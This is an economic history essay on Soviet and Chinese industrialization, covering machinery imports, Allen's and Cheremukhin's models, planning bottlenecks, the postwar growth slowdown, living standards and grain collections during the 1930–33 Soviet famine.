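| China 1953–57 | 9% | about 6% | 12 years | 18% | Soviet plants and advisers |
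| China 1958–62 | −2% | about −2% | Output fell | 4% | Soviet deliveries until 1960, then very few |
| China 1963–78 | 8% | about 6% | 12 years | 12% | Few until the early 1970s, then Western and Japanese plants |

Foreign machines probably helped the Soviet economy more than the growth in total output suggests. Total output grew slowest when the country imported the most, but industry grew by 11 per cent a year in that phase. The total hardly rose because collectivization wrecked farming. The imported machines also took time to become useful, as they had at Stalingrad, so equipment bought in 1930 and 1931 contributed mostly after 1932.

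The slowdown after 1937 fits the idea that industry had used up the gains from its imported equipment. But the government was also arresting engineers and managers and switching factories to weapons production, and both could also have slowed growth. Moorsteen's index of civilian machinery fell by about a tenth between 1937 and 1940. Growth rates alone can't show how much each cause mattered.

China's 6 per cent growth rate for 1963–78 is misleadingly high because the period starts just after the famine. Maddison's figures give about 4 per cent a year from 1957, before the Great Leap, to 1978, a doubling time of 17 years. China grew more slowly after 1957 than it had with full Soviet help, but the Leap and the Cultural Revolution would have slowed growth whatever machines it could buy.

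### How much was recovery from war

A country rebuilding after a war can grow fast because it still has the land, the skills and some of the factories. The Russian economy collapsed after 1917. Markevich and Harrison (2011), in *Great War, Civil War, and Recovery*, found that it did somewhat better during the First World War than economists had thought, and correspondingly worse during the civil war.

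By Nutter's figures, industrial output in 1928 was only slightly above its 1913 level. Khanin (2022), in *From realism to utopia*, argues that it was still below that level, and that quality was much lower than before the revolution because so many skilled workers and engineers had died or emigrated. He also thinks 1916 is a better benchmark than 1913 for electricity, chemicals and machine building, which expanded during the war. Industry trebled in the 1930s, so either way only a small part of that growth can have come from regaining old output levels.

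The objection is much stronger if recovery means catching up with where the economy would have been without war and revolution. Harrison (1998), in *Trends in Soviet Labour Productivity, 1928–1985*, estimates that output per head grew by 1.7 per cent a year between 1885 and 1913, and that the upheavals of 1914–28 left it 27 per cent lower than it would otherwise have been. Estimates of growth after 1928 give different dates for the return to the old trend. In an early set of slides by Cheremukhin, Golosov and colleagues (2012), output per head rises by 80 per cent in twelve years, which would have closed the gap in about 1938. Maddison's slower rate, just under 4 per cent a year, would have closed it in about 1943. Nintil, a blog that uses Maddison's data, also suggests that the recovery could be dated as ending in about 1938.

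Most of the growth in output per head before the war therefore only brought the country back to its old trend. But economies do not return to a trend automatically. Harrison estimates that the Second World War permanently lowered Soviet output per head by about 11 per cent, even though growth resumed. The factories of the 1930s were mostly new, and someone had to decide to build them. It is less clear whether a different government would have built as much.

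### Robert Allen's simulations

Allen, an economic historian at Oxford, tried to answer this question with a model of the Soviet economy made up of about fifty equations. It tracks farming and the production of capital and consumer goods from 1928 to 1939. He ran it first with the policies the government followed, then changed them one at a time.

The first policy was to put more capital goods back into the industries that made them. The share of those industries' machinery and construction that went back into them rose from about 7 per cent in the 1920s to 23 per cent by the mid-1930s. The second policy was to give factories soft budgets. A factory with a hard budget has to cover its costs, so it stops hiring when an extra worker would produce less than his wage. A factory with a soft budget has an output target and can get bank credit to meet it, so it keeps hiring. The third policy was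 collectivization, which Allen compared with the free trade in food under the New Economic Policy.

The table combines Allen's results for total output and for buildings and equipment outside farming, from *The rise and decline of the Soviet economy* (2001). All figures are in billions of rubles at 1937 prices.

| Economy | Total output | Capital outside farming |
|---|---|---|
| Actual, 1928 | 200.9 | 136.3 |
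| Simulated 1939: 7% reinvested, hard budgets, free food market | 240.6 | 162.9 |
| Simulated 1939: 23% reinvested, hard budgets, free food market | 290.3 | 258.7 |
| Simulated 1939: 23% reinvested, soft budgets, free food market | 348.3 | 318.0 |
| Simulated 1939: 23% reinvested, soft budgets, collective farms | 364.6 | 343.9 |
| Actual, 1939 | 344.9 | 344.7 |

Putting more capital goods back into heavy industry raises output in 1939 by 21 per cent, and soft budgets add another 20 per cent. Collectivization adds only 5 per cent, mostly by pushing people off the land and into the cities, and Allen concludes that the Soviet Union could have grown almost as fast without it. The results for capital are similar. The 2001 paper's text puts the gain from reinvestment at 90 per cent, but the numbers in its table work out to 59 per cent, which is still by far the largest effect.

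Soft budgets help in the model because the countryside had more workers than it needed. Allen compared European Russia with the North American plains from the Dakotas to Alberta, which have a similar climate. Grain yields per hectare and milk per cow were about the same, but the average North American farm was eight times larger. He inferred that many Russians could leave farming with little loss of food, so a factory job was worth creating even if the worker produced less than he was paid. The gain would end once the spare workers had moved.

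The model is not accurate enough to settle the argument about collectivization. With collective farms, simulated output in 1939 is 19.7 billion rubles too high, which is more than the 16.3 billion gain that Allen credits to collectivization. The simulation without collective farms comes closer to the actual figure. Collectivization probably had a small effect on total output by 1939, but we can't tell whether it was positive. We can be much more confident that reinvestment and hiring had large effects, and Allen's capital figures show that reinvestment has about the same effect with either kind of budget.

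The evidence supports the claim that the Soviet Union could expand mainly with its own output once it had foreign machines and designs. Allen goes further, concluding that it did not need to export wheat and import machinery to grow fast, because its own capital goods industries could supply the new equipment. His simulations do not test this, since they vary three policies but not access to foreign machines. Most of the machine tools installed under the First Five-Year Plan were foreign, and those tools then made much of the Soviet equipment that he counts as domestic.

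### The two-sector model

Cheremukhin, Golosov and colleagues (2013), in *Was Stalin Necessary for Russia's Economic Development?*, used a different method and reached a more negative conclusion. They modelled an economy with two sectors, agriculture and everything else, and built new figures for output, labour and capital in each, covering the Russian Empire from 1885 to 1913 and the Soviet Union from 1928 to 1940.

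The economists first calculated the productivity of each sector, then asked what obstacles would make a market economy behave as Russia's did. If an extra worker would add 3 rubles a day to output in industry but 1 ruble in farming, people facing no obstacles would move to industry until the two amounts were equal. If they do not move, the economists treat the gap as if it were a tax of two thirds on industrial work. They call such a gap a wedge, and calculated similar wedges for investment and for the prices of goods. The method can describe the Soviet economy without assuming working markets, because it needs only the quantities that people produced and used.

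Finally, they replaced the Soviet wedges and productivity with Tsarist or Japanese ones and recalculated how the economy would have grown. People in this model choose how much to save and where to work, whereas in Allen's model the researcher sets the share of capital goods that goes back into heavy industry and a rule for how many people move to the cities.

Sergei Guriev, one of the four economists, explained the main result in an interview, Broadstreet's *What Did Stalinist Industrialization Accomplish?*. At the start of Soviet industrialization, 87 per cent of workers were in farming and produced 48 per cent of output. The other 13 per cent produced 52 per cent, about seven times as much per worker. If productivity in both sectors stayed the same, moving 20 out of every 100 workers from farms to other jobs would raise national output by 69 per cent, an 80 per cent gain from the new jobs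 minus an 11 per cent loss from farming.

Cheremukhin and colleagues found that productivity fell by 19 per cent in farming between 1928 and 1932 and by 33 per cent in the rest of the economy between 1928 and 1933. By 1940 farming had returned to its old trend, but the rest of the economy was still well below its trend. They blame the deportation of the most productive peasants, the loss of draft animals, untrained factory workers and the purges of engineers. The scrapped castings and broken machines at Stalingrad are an example of the same problem in one factory.

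A rough check supports them. In their summary on VoxEU, a website for economists, they write that about 30 per cent of the labour force left farming. By Guriev's arithmetic, that alone should have doubled output per worker, even before counting the new machines. Output per head rose by 80 per cent in their early figures, but Harrison estimates that the share of the population in work rose from about a third to 45 per cent, so output per worker rose by only about a third. Part of the shortfall arises because the arithmetic overstates the expected gain, since a peasant new to a factory produces less than an experienced worker there. Still, the gap is large enough that falling productivity probably explains much of it.

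### Where the two sides part

Both sides agree that growth came mainly from moving people and capital out of farming, and that it did not require collectivization. They disagree about productivity, partly because they measure it differently. Allen uses economy-wide figures, which show output growing by 5.8 per cent a year between 1928 and 1940, combined inputs by 4.0 and productivity by 1.7. When someone moves from a farm to a factory and produces more there, this method counts the gain as higher productivity, while the two-sector model counts it as a gain from moving. Productivity can therefore rise in the economy as a whole while it falls in factories.

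A larger disagreement is about what would have happened without the revolution. Cheremukhin and colleagues extended the Tsarist trend to 1940, with productivity rising by about 1.5 per cent a year in farming and 0.7 per cent elsewhere. They found that the Soviet economy did only slightly better than that trend by 1940, and that consumers lost a great deal in the meantime. But their main Tsarist path assumes the larger capital stock Russia would have had without war and revolution, so part of the Soviet shortfall dates from before 1928, when Stalin's programme began. They point out that even a Tsarist-style economy would have grown quickly from the low capital stock of 1928.

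Allen doubts that the Tsarist trend could have continued. He calculates that more than half of the growth before 1913 came from farming and from moving and selling farm products, while the world price of wheat was rising. The price collapsed between the wars. Among the other wheat exporters, Australia stagnated, Argentina and India declined, and only Canada did well. He thinks Russia would have been more like Latin America or India than like Western Europe.

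According to a VoxEU article, the drop in trade explains part of the Soviet shift to industry, because a market economy would also have moved workers and capital into industry if grain bought fewer foreign goods. This matters for judging any closed economy. A country that can no longer exchange grain for machines has to make more machines itself, so industry's share of its economy rises even if the country becomes no richer.

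Because wheat prices collapsed, simply extending the Tsarist trend is too optimistic for farming, but the effect of the collapse on industry is less clear. In the published version of their paper, *The Industrialization and Economic Development of Russia*, Cheremukhin, Golosov and colleagues (2017) identify monopoly and barriers to new firms as the main reason the Tsarist economy failed to industrialize. In the interview, Guriev said that a Tsarist economy without these obstacles would have had output per head in 1940 about 50 per cent higher than the Soviet Union's. That figure assumes a government willing to break up the monopolies, which the Tsarist government had not been.

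### The comparison with Japan

Japan is the best comparison because it had about the same income per head as Russia in 1913 and had been growing at a similar rate. By Maddison's figures, Japan's total output grew by about 4.5 per cent a year between 1928 and 1940, slightly slower than the Soviet Union's 5.1. But between 1913 and 1940, which includes the First World War and the Russian civil war, income per head grew by about 2.7 per cent a year in Japan and 1.4 per cent in Russia and the Soviet Union.

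The choice of years can therefore reverse the ranking. Allen compares countries from 1928 to 1970 and finds that the Soviet Union grew faster than any other country outside the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and that only Japan did clearly better. Nintil objects that starting in 1922 or 1928 makes Soviet growth look better, and that starting a few years later gives a very different picture. Allen's comparison is still useful because, unlike the Soviet Union, most countries that were poor in 1928 fell further behind the rich ones.

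Japan industrialized successfully with foreign trade, selling silk and cotton cloth abroad and buying machines and raw materials. Its industrial productivity growth sped up between the wars, while Soviet industrial productivity fell. Cheremukhin and colleagues calculate that Russia would have done much better with Japan's productivity growth and wedges. But Japan also ruled Korea and Taiwan as colonies, and its growth in the late 1930s depended heavily on arms production for its war in China.

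China does worse in a similar comparison. Between the early 1950s and 1978, the economies of Taiwan and South Korea grew by roughly 7 to 9 per cent a year, against about 4.4 per cent for China in Maddison's tables. Taiwan and South Korea both received American aid and could buy Western and Japanese machines throughout the period.

### The two-sector model applied to China

The same four economists applied their method to China for the years 1953 to 2012 in *The Economy of People's Republic of China from 1953* (Cheremukhin, Golosov and colleagues, 2015). Yan Bai summarized their results at a 2017 workshop (*Discussion of "The Economy of People's Republic of China from 1953"*). In the radical years, such as the Great Leap, productivity fell, but so did the barriers that kept workers in farming. Stalin's first plan had followed the same pattern.

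In *The Political Development Cycle*, Cheremukhin, Golosov and colleagues (2023) study China's repeated shifts in economic policy between 1953 and 1978. Under what they call left policies, associated with Mao, the government pushed people and resources into industry at the expense of farming. Under right policies, associated with more pragmatic leaders, it gave more priority to food and let industry grow more slowly. They attribute large losses to how the government carried out both policies in an already inefficient economy.

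The reversals help explain why China gained less than the Soviet Union from moving workers out of farming. When the Leap failed, the government sent about 20 million people back from the towns to the villages. By official figures, farming's share of Chinese employment fell only from about 84 per cent in 1952 to about 71 per cent in 1978. The Soviet Union moved a larger share of its workers out of farming in 12 years than China did in those 26.

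## Shortages that could not be imported away

Workers who left Soviet farms were supposed to raise output as soon as they reached a factory, but many new factories were short of steel, fuel or spare parts. A bottleneck is an input whose shortage holds back production when every other input is available. If a plant had the workers, machines and metal for a tractor worth 3,500 rubles and lacked only a 50-ruble bearing, one more bearing would add a whole tractor to the country's output.

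A country that trades can usually buy the bearing abroad for about 50 rubles' worth of exports. A closed economy has to run down its stocks, find a substitute, take bearings from another user, or make more, which may take years if it first has to build a bearing plant. If none of these works, the tractor plant stands idle.

Trade cannot relieve every bottleneck, because no country can quickly import a railway network or a million experienced workers. So for each Soviet shortage, it matters whether more imports would have helped, and whether the government could have avoided the shortage by expanding more slowly or arresting fewer people.

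### How a steel shortage spreads

Gosplan's material balances matched the supply of each good to its uses, so they worked only if every supplier delivered the planned amount. A made-up case shows what happens when one falls short. An economy makes 100 tonnes of steel a year and plans to make 120 next year by building ten furnaces that each make 2 tonnes a year. This year's plan gives 30 tonnes to machine works, 40 to the furnace sites and 30 to everyone else. The machine works turn their steel into 100 machines and send half of them to the furnace sites. Each furnace therefore takes 4 tonnes of steel and 5 machines to build.

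Then coal arrives late, and the steelworks make only 90 tonnes of steel. Planners cut every user's steel by 10 per cent. The machine works get 27 tonnes and make 90 machines. The furnace sites get 36 tonnes and 45 machines, enough for nine furnaces. Next year the country makes 118 tonnes of steel instead of 120.

That result assumes that builders concentrate on nine sites. If all ten sites get equal shares, every furnace is nine-tenths built and none works. The country starts the next year able to make 100 tonnes instead of 120. The shortfall grows from 10 per cent to 17 per cent, even if the coal now arrives on time. The machine works again get less steel than planned. Importing 10 tonnes of steel in the first year would have prevented this.

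In a real economy the chain has many more links. Merchants and Mechanics' *An Economic History of Russia* (2017), a blog about the later Soviet decades, quotes an account of the effects of a decision to produce more oil. Oilfields needed pipe and railway lines, which needed steel. Making steel required ore, coking coal and machines, and these needed more steel. Planners kept amending the figures and never finished. They drew up balances for fewer than 30,000 of about 12 million goods, so a shortage could easily start with a good that had no balance.

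High targets made shortages more likely. According to *Soviet Strategy for Economic Growth*, planners drawing up the first plan set the main targets for electricity, steel and machine tools "intuitively" from rough estimates of what was available, then used those to work out targets for the other branches. If they planned to supply 120 tonnes of steel from works that could make only 100, users would be 20 tonnes short even if nothing else went wrong.

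According to Lin's encyclopedia entry *Material Balances*, managers expected high targets, so they protected themselves by ordering more inputs than they needed and reporting less capacity than they had. A manager who expected to receive 80 per cent of his order would ask for 125 tonnes to get 100. When many managers did this, planners could not tell which orders were inflated or how large the shortage was, and some factories hoarded steel that others needed.

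When a good ran short, planners cut supplies to the branches lowest on their priority list, usually those that made consumer goods. In the steel case, if planners supply the machine works and the furnaces in full, a 10 per cent shortage leaves the makers of stoves and bed frames with 20 tonnes instead of 30, a third less. The system kept the most important projects going, but it could also create new bottlenecks, as when the Great Leap's steel campaign took workers away from the harvest.

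### The main Soviet bottlenecks

Official statistics on physical output show where the strain was greatest. Western economists trusted these statistics more than the official ruble totals, though the figures don't measure quality. A tonne-kilometre is one tonne carried one kilometre. The 1940 figures include territory the Soviet Union had annexed since 1939, which accounts for much of the increase in railway lines.

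| | 1928 | 1932 | 1937 | 1940 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rail freight, billion tonne-km | 93 | 169 | 355 | 415 |
| Railway lines, thousand km | 77 | 82 | 85 | 106 |
| Steel, million tonnes | 4.3 | 5.9 | 17.7 | 18.3 |
| Motor vehicles, thousand | 1 | 24 | 200 | 145 |
| Cotton cloth, billion metres | 2.7 | 2.7 | 3.4 | 4.0 |
| Woollen cloth, million metres | 87 | 89 | 108 | 120 |

Railways were a bottleneck for almost every other industry. Between 1928 and 1932 freight rose by about 80 per cent while the network grew by only 6 per cent, and coal and ore piled up at the mines for lack of wagons. The planners had added to the load by supplying Magnitogorsk with coal from Siberia, more than 2,000 kilometres away. Imports would have helped only a little, because the country already built its own locomotives and wagons. The government eventually relieved the bottleneck domestically, with heavier locomotives,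 automatic brakes and stricter timetables. By 1937 each kilometre of line carried twice as much freight as in 1932.

The steel shortage owed more to the lack of trade. The first five-year plan set a target of over 10 million tonnes a year by its end, but output hardly changed between 1930 and 1932 and was still just under 6 million. The investment rate had doubled, and nearly everything the government was building needed steel. Imported metal covered part of the gap until the currency crisis, but the shortage began before the import cuts, because the government had started far more projects than its steelworks could supply. Output trebled between 1932 and 1937, once the new works were running.

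Labour was short even though millions of people were leaving the villages. The plan had allowed for just under 16 million wage and salary earners by 1932–33, but there were nearly 23 million in 1932. Untrained workers and idle machines produced less than planned, so managers hired more people to make up the difference. Workers also kept moving in search of better food and housing, and factories could hardly train people who stayed for only a few months. In 1930, departures from large-scale industry were about one and a half times the average workforce, and in coal mining they were nearly three times.

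Turnover in large-scale industry fell below 90 per cent by 1935, partly because living conditions improved and partly because the government punished people for leaving or missing work. From November 1932 a worker could lose his job, ration card and factory housing for one day's absence. Foreign instructors might have shortened the training, as McLean did in the Stalingrad foundry, but they could not have made workers stay. The main causes of turnover were haste, bad living conditions and a system that let managers hire without regard to cost.

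Unfinished construction tied up steel, bricks and labour without adding to output. Magnitogorsk had only two of its eight planned blast furnaces by the end of 1932 and four by the end of 1933, and builders did not finish the fifth until 1942. Ministries had reason to start as many projects as they could, because existing sites had a stronger claim on next year's materials. Planning and haste did more harm here than the lack of foreign trade. Foreign currency shortages delayed some equipment, but buildings also stood half finished for lack of ordinary Soviet steel.

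Cotton and wool are the clearest case of a shortage caused by import cuts. The first five-year plan called for cotton cloth output to rise by about three quarters, but output stayed flat because the government had cut textile and leather imports to pay for machines. A larger cotton harvest in Central Asia roughly made up for the lost cotton imports. Nothing similar replaced the lost wool imports, because peasants killed much of their livestock during forced collectivization. The number of sheep and goats fell from about 147 million in 1928 to about 50 million in 1933, so Soviet mills lost domestic wool at the same time as foreign wool.

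The effects of closure to trade often cannot be fully separated from those of repression. The VoxEU article notes that collectivization was partly meant to provide grain for export, but it reduced farm output and so hindered equipment imports. Falling grain prices would have reduced those imports anyway, but collectivization also left the government with less to sell.

The shortages of 1937–40 had different causes. Steel output rose by only 3 per cent in three years, and freight growth slowed from about 16 per cent a year to about 5. The arrests of engineers and managers had spread to railway officials, and the survivors had reason to avoid risks. Rearmament raised defence spending from about 17 to 33 per cent of the state budget, and the army took several million men of working age. Motor vehicle output fell by over a quarter as factories turned to weapons. In June 1940 the government made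 it a crime to quit a job without permission.

Foreign governments contributed a little to the later shortages. After the Soviet attack on Finland in late 1939, the United States asked its companies not to sell the Soviet Union aircraft or certain metals and equipment used to make them. But American firms were already selling much less to the Soviet Union than they had in 1931, and the industrial slowdown had begun two years before the request. Arrests and rearmament explain more of the slowdown.

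### When the spare workers ran out

In the 1930s the Soviet government could relieve many bottlenecks by sending more people, but this became harder after the war. Allen reprints annual percentage growth rates that the economist Gur Ofer compiled.

| | Output | Labour | Capital | Productivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1950–60 | 5.7 | 1.2 | 9.5 | 1.6 |
| 1960–70 | 5.2 | 1.7 | 8.0 | 1.5 |
| 1970–75 | 3.7 | 1.7 | 7.9 | 0.0 |
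| 1975–80 | 2.6 | 1.2 | 6.8 | −0.4 |
| 1980–85 | 2.0 | 0.7 | 6.3 | −0.5 |

Capital grew several times as fast as labour throughout, so capital per worker doubled about three times in 35 years. Factories increasingly struggled to staff their machines. Allen cites a study in which the share of first-shift jobs left unfilled rose from 1 per cent in 1960 to 12 per cent in 1985. In the 1970s a research director at Gosplan estimated that 10 to 12 per cent of newly added equipment and buildings went unused for lack of workers.

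The economist Martin Weitzman argued in 1970 that this explained the slowdown. The productivity column above assumes that a country can replace workers with machines fairly easily, and Weitzman tested whether this was true of the Soviet Union. He estimated a production function, an equation that relates output *Y* to capital *K* and labour *L*:

*Y* = *A* × (*h* × *K*^(−*p*) + (1 − *h*) × *L*^(−*p*))^(−1/*p*)

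*A* is the level of technology and *h* sets the relative importance of capital. The elasticity of substitution, 1/(1 + *p*), measures how easily one input can replace the other. When capital per worker rises by 1 per cent, the output gained from one more machine, relative to one more worker, falls by 1 per cent divided by the elasticity. The fall is 1 per cent at an elasticity of 1, and about 2.5 per cent at Weitzman's estimate of 0.403. At an elasticity of zero, each machine needs a fixed number of workers, so extra machines without extra workers add nothing.

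The next table applies this formula to an economy that keeps doubling its capital while its workforce and technology stay the same. The second row uses later estimates by Brendan Beare, and the third keeps his figure for *h* but sets the elasticity to 1.

| Elasticity | Output gain, first doubling | Second doubling | Third doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 (Weitzman) | 43% | 21% | 9% |
| 0.75 (Beare) | 42% | 36% | 31% |
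| 1 | 44% | 44% | 44% |

The first doubling looks almost the same in all three rows, so an economy could invest heavily for years before anyone noticed the difference. Under Weitzman's estimates, output could never quite double, however much capital the country added. This limit comes from labour, so it would apply to a closed economy that needs workers to run its machines and cannot add workers as quickly as machines.

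Allen put Weitzman's estimates into a simple growth model with the actual Soviet investment rates. The model came within 10 per cent of actual output per head in 1989, with no fall in productivity growth. Despite the close fit, Allen does not accept the model's explanation, because a model in which planners wasted more and more investment would also show capital rising much faster than output.

### Easterly, Fischer and their critics

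Easterly and Fischer (1995), in *The Soviet Economic Decline*, extended Weitzman's argument to the whole economy up to 1987. They found an elasticity of substitution between capital and labour of 0.37 and productivity growth of about 1.1 per cent a year in every decade. On this reading, growth slowed because of diminishing returns to capital, while technology kept improving at the same rate. They also found that, after allowing for investment and education, Soviet growth between 1960 and 1989 was the worst in the world. According to Nintil, the comparison implied that income per head should have grown by about 4.7 per cent a year, twice as fast as it did.

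Easterly and Fischer also noted that Japan and South Korea had raised capital relative to output about as much as the Soviet Union had, without the same slowdown. They attributed the difference to the low Soviet elasticity of substitution between capital and labor, but could not firmly explain why it was so low.

Beare (2008), in *The Soviet Economic Decline Revisited*, found an error in their equation. They had let productivity grow at a different rate in each decade, but had applied each new rate all the way back to the start of the period. Suppose productivity grows by 2 per cent a year for ten years, reaching about 22 per cent above its starting level, and then grows by 1 per cent the next year. It should then be about 23 per cent above that level, but their equation would put it only about 12 per cent above, a sudden fall. Because almost any difference between the decades' estimated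 rates would create a jump like this, the error probably helped make productivity growth look constant.

Saul (2017) reran the calculations in a set of seminar slides, *Low elasticity of substitution or extensive growth?* In the corrected results, the elasticity rises to 0.75, and yearly productivity growth falls from 2.9 per cent in the 1950s to 1.35 in the 1960s, 0.6 in the 1970s and −0.1 in the 1980s. These estimates are much less precise than the original ones. Easterly and Fischer (2008) accepted the criticism in *Reply to Brendan Beare* but found that a modified equation still gave a low elasticity. Saul reports that the modified equation also shows productivity growth falling sharply, so it supports both explanations. Using different output and labour data, Saul found an elasticity of 0.69.

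The elasticity is therefore likely below 1, but 0.4 is probably too precise. The estimates come from a single country over fewer than 40 years, during which capital rose and growth slowed together. With so little variation, the effects of falling productivity are hard to distinguish from those of diminishing returns.

Harrison explains the early part of the slowdown differently. He argues that Soviet output per worker grew quickly after the war because it was returning to its earlier path, and that growth slowed in the 1960s as the recovery ended. He finds clear evidence of something worse than this only from the 1970s. If he is right, Weitzman's data, which ended around 1970, mostly covered the end of a recovery.

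### Where the investment went

Allen thinks the low elasticity is an illusion created by bad investment decisions, and uses steel as his example. In the 1960s and 1970s the Soviet Union built eight large steelworks on new sites, and productivity rose. Planners then put most of the investment into old works, where adding capacity cost 55 per cent more and managers kept their surplus workers. Between 1975 and 1985 the capital stock in iron and steel rose by 55 per cent and employment by 9 per cent, but output rose by only 10 per cent. A shortage of workers cannot fully explain this, since the industry was hiring.

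Kukić (2023), in *Technical change and the postwar slowdown in Soviet economic growth*, gives some support to both sides. He finds that the Soviet Union kept catching up with the United States in how efficiently it used labour, while its efficiency in using capital fell, mainly in buildings and other structures. He suggests that labour shortages and poor investment policy left many structures unfinished and idle, but this is a hypothesis and he did not count the idle buildings. If he is right, the problem of the half-built sites of 1932 was still holding back growth decades later.

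Allen also blames the arms race, which took engineers and scientists away from civilian industry. Harrison, in a review that Nintil quotes, doubts that bad plans are enough of an explanation. He argues that soft budgets had rewarded lying and waste since the 1930s, and that these incentives, which had helped cause the shortages, were still there. Because they also existed during the fast-growth years, they explain the timing of the slowdown less well than the end of surplus labour does, but they help explain why factories adapted so badly when workers became scarce.

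In Allen's account, the lack of foreign trade matters most for raw materials. The Soviet government tried to supply itself with nearly every mineral, even when the best deposits were running out. The iron content of its ore fell from 44.5 to 34.7 per cent, and in 1982 miners had to move 8 tonnes of rock for each tonne of usable ore, up from 5 in 1977. In the oil industry, the capital stock grew 2.4-fold in ten years while output rose by about a fifth. (Allen's text says that output fell by 21 per cent, but his productivity figures are consistent only with a rise of that size.) Japan, which had few minerals, bought ore and coal from whichever country sold them most cheaply.

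The Soviet government could have imported more minerals or used less energy. Saving energy was difficult because most factories, farms and homes had no meters, and Soviet industry could not make enough of them. The government did import when a shortage threatened one of its most important projects. In the 1980s it needed 21,000 kilometres of very wide steel pipe for six pipelines to carry Siberian gas to Europe. It bought nearly all the pipe abroad because building mills to make it would have taken too long. Without foreign suppliers, it would have had to build the mills first.

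## Who paid for the growth

Fast investment leaves people with fewer goods in the short run. Doing without foreign loans and imports adds to that loss, because the country must build every machine itself or buy it with its exports. Coercion takes people's property, freedom or lives. The Soviet and Chinese drives combined all three in the same years, and historians often treat the resulting losses as a single burden of industrialization.

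Suppose an economy produces 100 units a year, invests 12 and consumes 88. If it raises investment to 26, consumption falls to 74. If foreigners lend it 6 units, consumption falls only to 80, and the country repays the loan later out of a larger output. Now suppose there is no loan, officials seize the farmers' grain, and the farmers lose their draught animals. Output falls to 90 and consumption to 64. This further 10-unit fall in consumption does not add to investment, and if most of the loss falls on one group, many of its members may die.

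### Consumption and investment

Household consumption made up four fifths of Russia's national spending in 1913 and barely more than half in 1940, according to Harrison. Output per head rose by 50 per cent between those years. If output per head in 1913 is set at 100, consumption per head went from about 80 to about 78, so the average person was no better off as a consumer.

Only part of the lost share went to new factories. The rest went to government services and the armed forces, and rearmament was already heavy by 1940. The comparison is approximate because the 1913 shares use 1913 prices and the later ones use 1937 costs.

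Foreign savers had financed part of the Russian Empire's investment in 1913. Stalin's government had only short-term credits, and Mao's had only a small Soviet loan. Larger long-term loans would still have left a heavy burden on both populations, since most of the materials and labour were domestic. But they would have let both governments export less food in the worst years.

### Living standards in the 1930s

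Allen finds that Soviet consumption per head rose by about a quarter between 1928 and the late 1930s, and the economists Holland Hunter and Janusz Szyrmer, who valued goods differently, got a similar result. Western economists had long believed that it fell slightly between 1928 and 1940. The older estimates started from what households spent and corrected for inflation, which is hard to do when the same loaf has one price on the ration and a far higher one in the market. The newer estimates add up the goods that farms and factories produced.

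Allen also finds that real wages fell in most urban occupations. Migration explains how average consumption could still rise. Suppose a villager consumes 100 units a year, a town dweller consumes 200, and 20 people in every 100 live in towns. The average is 120. Ten years later, villagers still consume 100, town dwellers consume only 170, and 35 people in every 100 live in towns. The average has risen to about 125 because the people who moved to town gained 70 units each, although nobody who stayed in the same place gained anything.

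According to Allen, most of the Soviet gain went to people who moved from the countryside to the cities. Workers who moved into better-paid jobs also gained, as did staff in administration, health and education. Collective farmers had to work much of the year for little or no pay and feed themselves from small plots.

The rise in consumption that Allen estimates is hard to reconcile with Harrison's shares. Allen's estimate starts from 1928 instead of 1913 and stops in the late 1930s, before rearmament had its full effect. But if consumption in 1928 was close to its 1913 level, as output per head was, nearly all of the gain would have had to disappear within two or three years of his end date. The safest conclusion is that average consumption fell sharply in the early 1930s, recovered after 1934, and was probably somewhat above its 1928 level by 1937 or 1938.

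Health improved more clearly. Russian life expectancy at birth rose from about 30 years in 1897 to over 40 in 1940, and average adult height also increased. These gains went to the people who survived the early 1930s.

### How the state took the grain

Before collectivization, a peasant household decided how much grain to eat, feed to its animals and sell. On a collective farm, the state took its share first. The farm delivered its quota at a low fixed price and paid state machine stations in grain for the use of their tractors. It also set aside seed. Members divided what was left according to the "labour days" the farm had credited to them for the amount and kind of work they had done.

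Collective farm members could be left with very little of the harvest. They received about 24 per cent of it in 1932, according to surveys of collective farms used in *The Years of Hunger* (Davies and Wheatcroft 2004), a history of Soviet farming in 1931–33. Members received 10 per cent in the grain-growing North Caucasus and between 13 and 18 per cent in Ukraine. In those two regions this came to about 250 grams per person a day, which also had to feed any livestock the household owned.

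Peasants resisted from the start. VoxEU reports that 1.4 million people took part in more than 6,500 riots in March 1930 alone. The government deported or imprisoned about two million people as "kulaks", or rich peasants. In August 1932 it introduced the death penalty for stealing grain from collective farms.

The table shows how much grain the state took, in millions of tonnes. Export figures cover the twelve months from July, so most of the exported grain came from that year's harvest.

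| Harvest | Official figure | Davies and Wheatcroft's range | State collections | Share collected | Exports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1930 | 83.5 | 73–77 | 22.1 | 29–30% | 5.8 |
| 1931 | 69.5 | 57–65 | 22.8 | 35–40% | 4.8 |
| 1932 | 69.9 | 55–60 | 18.5 | 31–34% | 1.4–1.6 |
| 1933 | 89.8 | 70–77 | 22.7 | 29–32% | 2.1–2.3 |

The official figure for 1933 is especially misleading because it measures the crop standing in the field, before harvest losses. The most damaging decision came in 1931, when the state collected slightly more than the year before even though the harvest had fallen by at least 8 million tonnes.

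The Soviet government exported about a quarter of the grain it collected from the 1930 harvest and a fifth of the grain it collected in 1931, mainly to pay for machines and the debts it had run up buying them. The rest went to towns, the army and industry, and the number of people who depended on state grain was growing by millions. Town dwellers ate about as much grain per head in 1932 as in 1928, but only a third as much meat.

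Some of the imported machines were tractors that replaced working animals lost because of the grain collections. Farms had 23 million tonnes of grain to feed animals in 1927/28 and only 10 to 12 million in 1932. Over the same period the number of working horses and oxen fell from about 30 million to 19 million, partly because peasants slaughtered or neglected them. Tractors had replaced less than half of the lost pulling power by 1932, so the Soviet Union was exporting grain to buy tractors and still had less power for ploughing than before.

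### The Soviet famine

Estimates of the deaths range from about 4.6 million to 8.5 million, and most of the difference comes from unregistered deaths. Davies and Wheatcroft start with the registered deaths in 1932 and 1933, which exceeded the normal number by about 2.9 million. Kazakhstan had no registration system, and another 1.3 to 1.5 million people probably died there, many of them herders who had lost their animals. About 0.3 million more died in labour camps and places of exile, which brings the total so far to about 4.6 million.

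Estimates of deaths in the Soviet famine of 1930–33 differ partly because some villages had stopped recording deaths. The census of January 1937 found 162 million people, about 6 million fewer than the births and deaths registered since 1926 implied. Kazakhstan and the camps account for 1.7 million of the gap. Three Russian demographers attributed nearly all the rest to the famine, for a total of 8.5 million famine deaths. Davies and Wheatcroft think officials missed infant deaths, and deaths in Central Asia and the Caucasus, throughout the decade. They therefore attribute only 1.1 million of the rest to the famine and estimate a total of 5.7 million, though they call the correction a guess. Harrison estimates about 6 million. Robert Conquest estimated 7 million (cited in Naumenko 2017).

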